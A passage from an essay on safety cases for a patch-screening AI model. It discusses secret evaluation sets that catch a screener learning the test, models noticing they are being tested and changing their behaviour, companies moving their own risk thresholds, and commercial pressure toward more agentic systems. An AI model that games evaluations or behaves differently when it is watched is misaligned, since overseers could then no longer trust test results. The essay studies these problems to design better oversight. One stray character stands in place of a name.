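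An outside evaluator can keep some patches secret to check whether retraining weakened the preference or mostly taught the screener the test. Suppose that before retraining, d is 2.3 points on both the company's patches and the evaluator's secret ones. If retraining lowers d to 0.2 on the company's patches but only to 2.1 on the evaluator's, the screener has mostly learned the test. If d falls to 0.2 on both, the preference may really be weaker. The evaluator can use each secret set only a few times, because the company learns something from every score it receives.

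卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines address a related problem by calling for companies to track whether models notice during training that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. If models do this more often, a company should treat that as a reason to widen its margin, even if d hasn't changed.

### Moving the limit

Critics of voluntary thresholds point out that companies can change the thresholds they set. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from the more ambitious ones it recommends to the industry. Fortune (2025) reports a similar change at OpenAI, which would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk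 if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk.

Outsiders may also disagree about whether a company has crossed its own limit. After the Hugging Face break-in, safety experts told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2026) that the models involved might have reached a risk level at which OpenAI's policies required it to act. Downes regards the company's November proposal for evolving limits as a way of saying there are none.

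The companies have a serious reply. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Some revisions were also overdue, since most of OpenAI's framework dated from December 2023 and OpenAI thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building.

This reply is weaker for a passivity tripwire. A rival's behaviour might be a reason to keep deploying a risky system, but it isn't evidence that the system has no goals. Withdrawing the passivity claim is also less disruptive than pausing development, because the company can continue if it has another sound argument. The company could make its limit harder to move by giving an outside auditor a copy before each test and applying any change only to later tests. If the screener failed and the company then raised the limit from 5 to 8 points, it would still have to report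 the failure.

### When usefulness requires agency

Another objection is that a low-agency system won't stay that way, because people will pay for more agency. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi writes, "It is not an agent? We can and will make it an agent." He expects competition to push companies into removing human oversight wherever it slows them down. Events in August 2026 partly fit his prediction. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or restricting some of their work, but neither was stopping.

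The objection is right for many products. A coding agent has to pursue a goal over many steps to be useful, so it would cross a low-agency tripwire immediately. Its developer should base the safety case on something else from the start.

The screener can do its job without pursuing goals, but the company will still be under pressure to make it more agentic through small improvements. Memory would help it notice an attacker who tries the same trick twice. A tool for running patches in a sandbox would expose bugs that it can't find by reading. Suppose the tool raised the share of harmful patches the screener blocks from 90% to 95%, halving the number it misses. That could well be worth having, but the company would have to repeat the initiative tests with the tool in place. If the screener failed them, the company would have to weigh the extra bugs it would catch against the need for a safety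 case that doesn't assume the screener has no goals.
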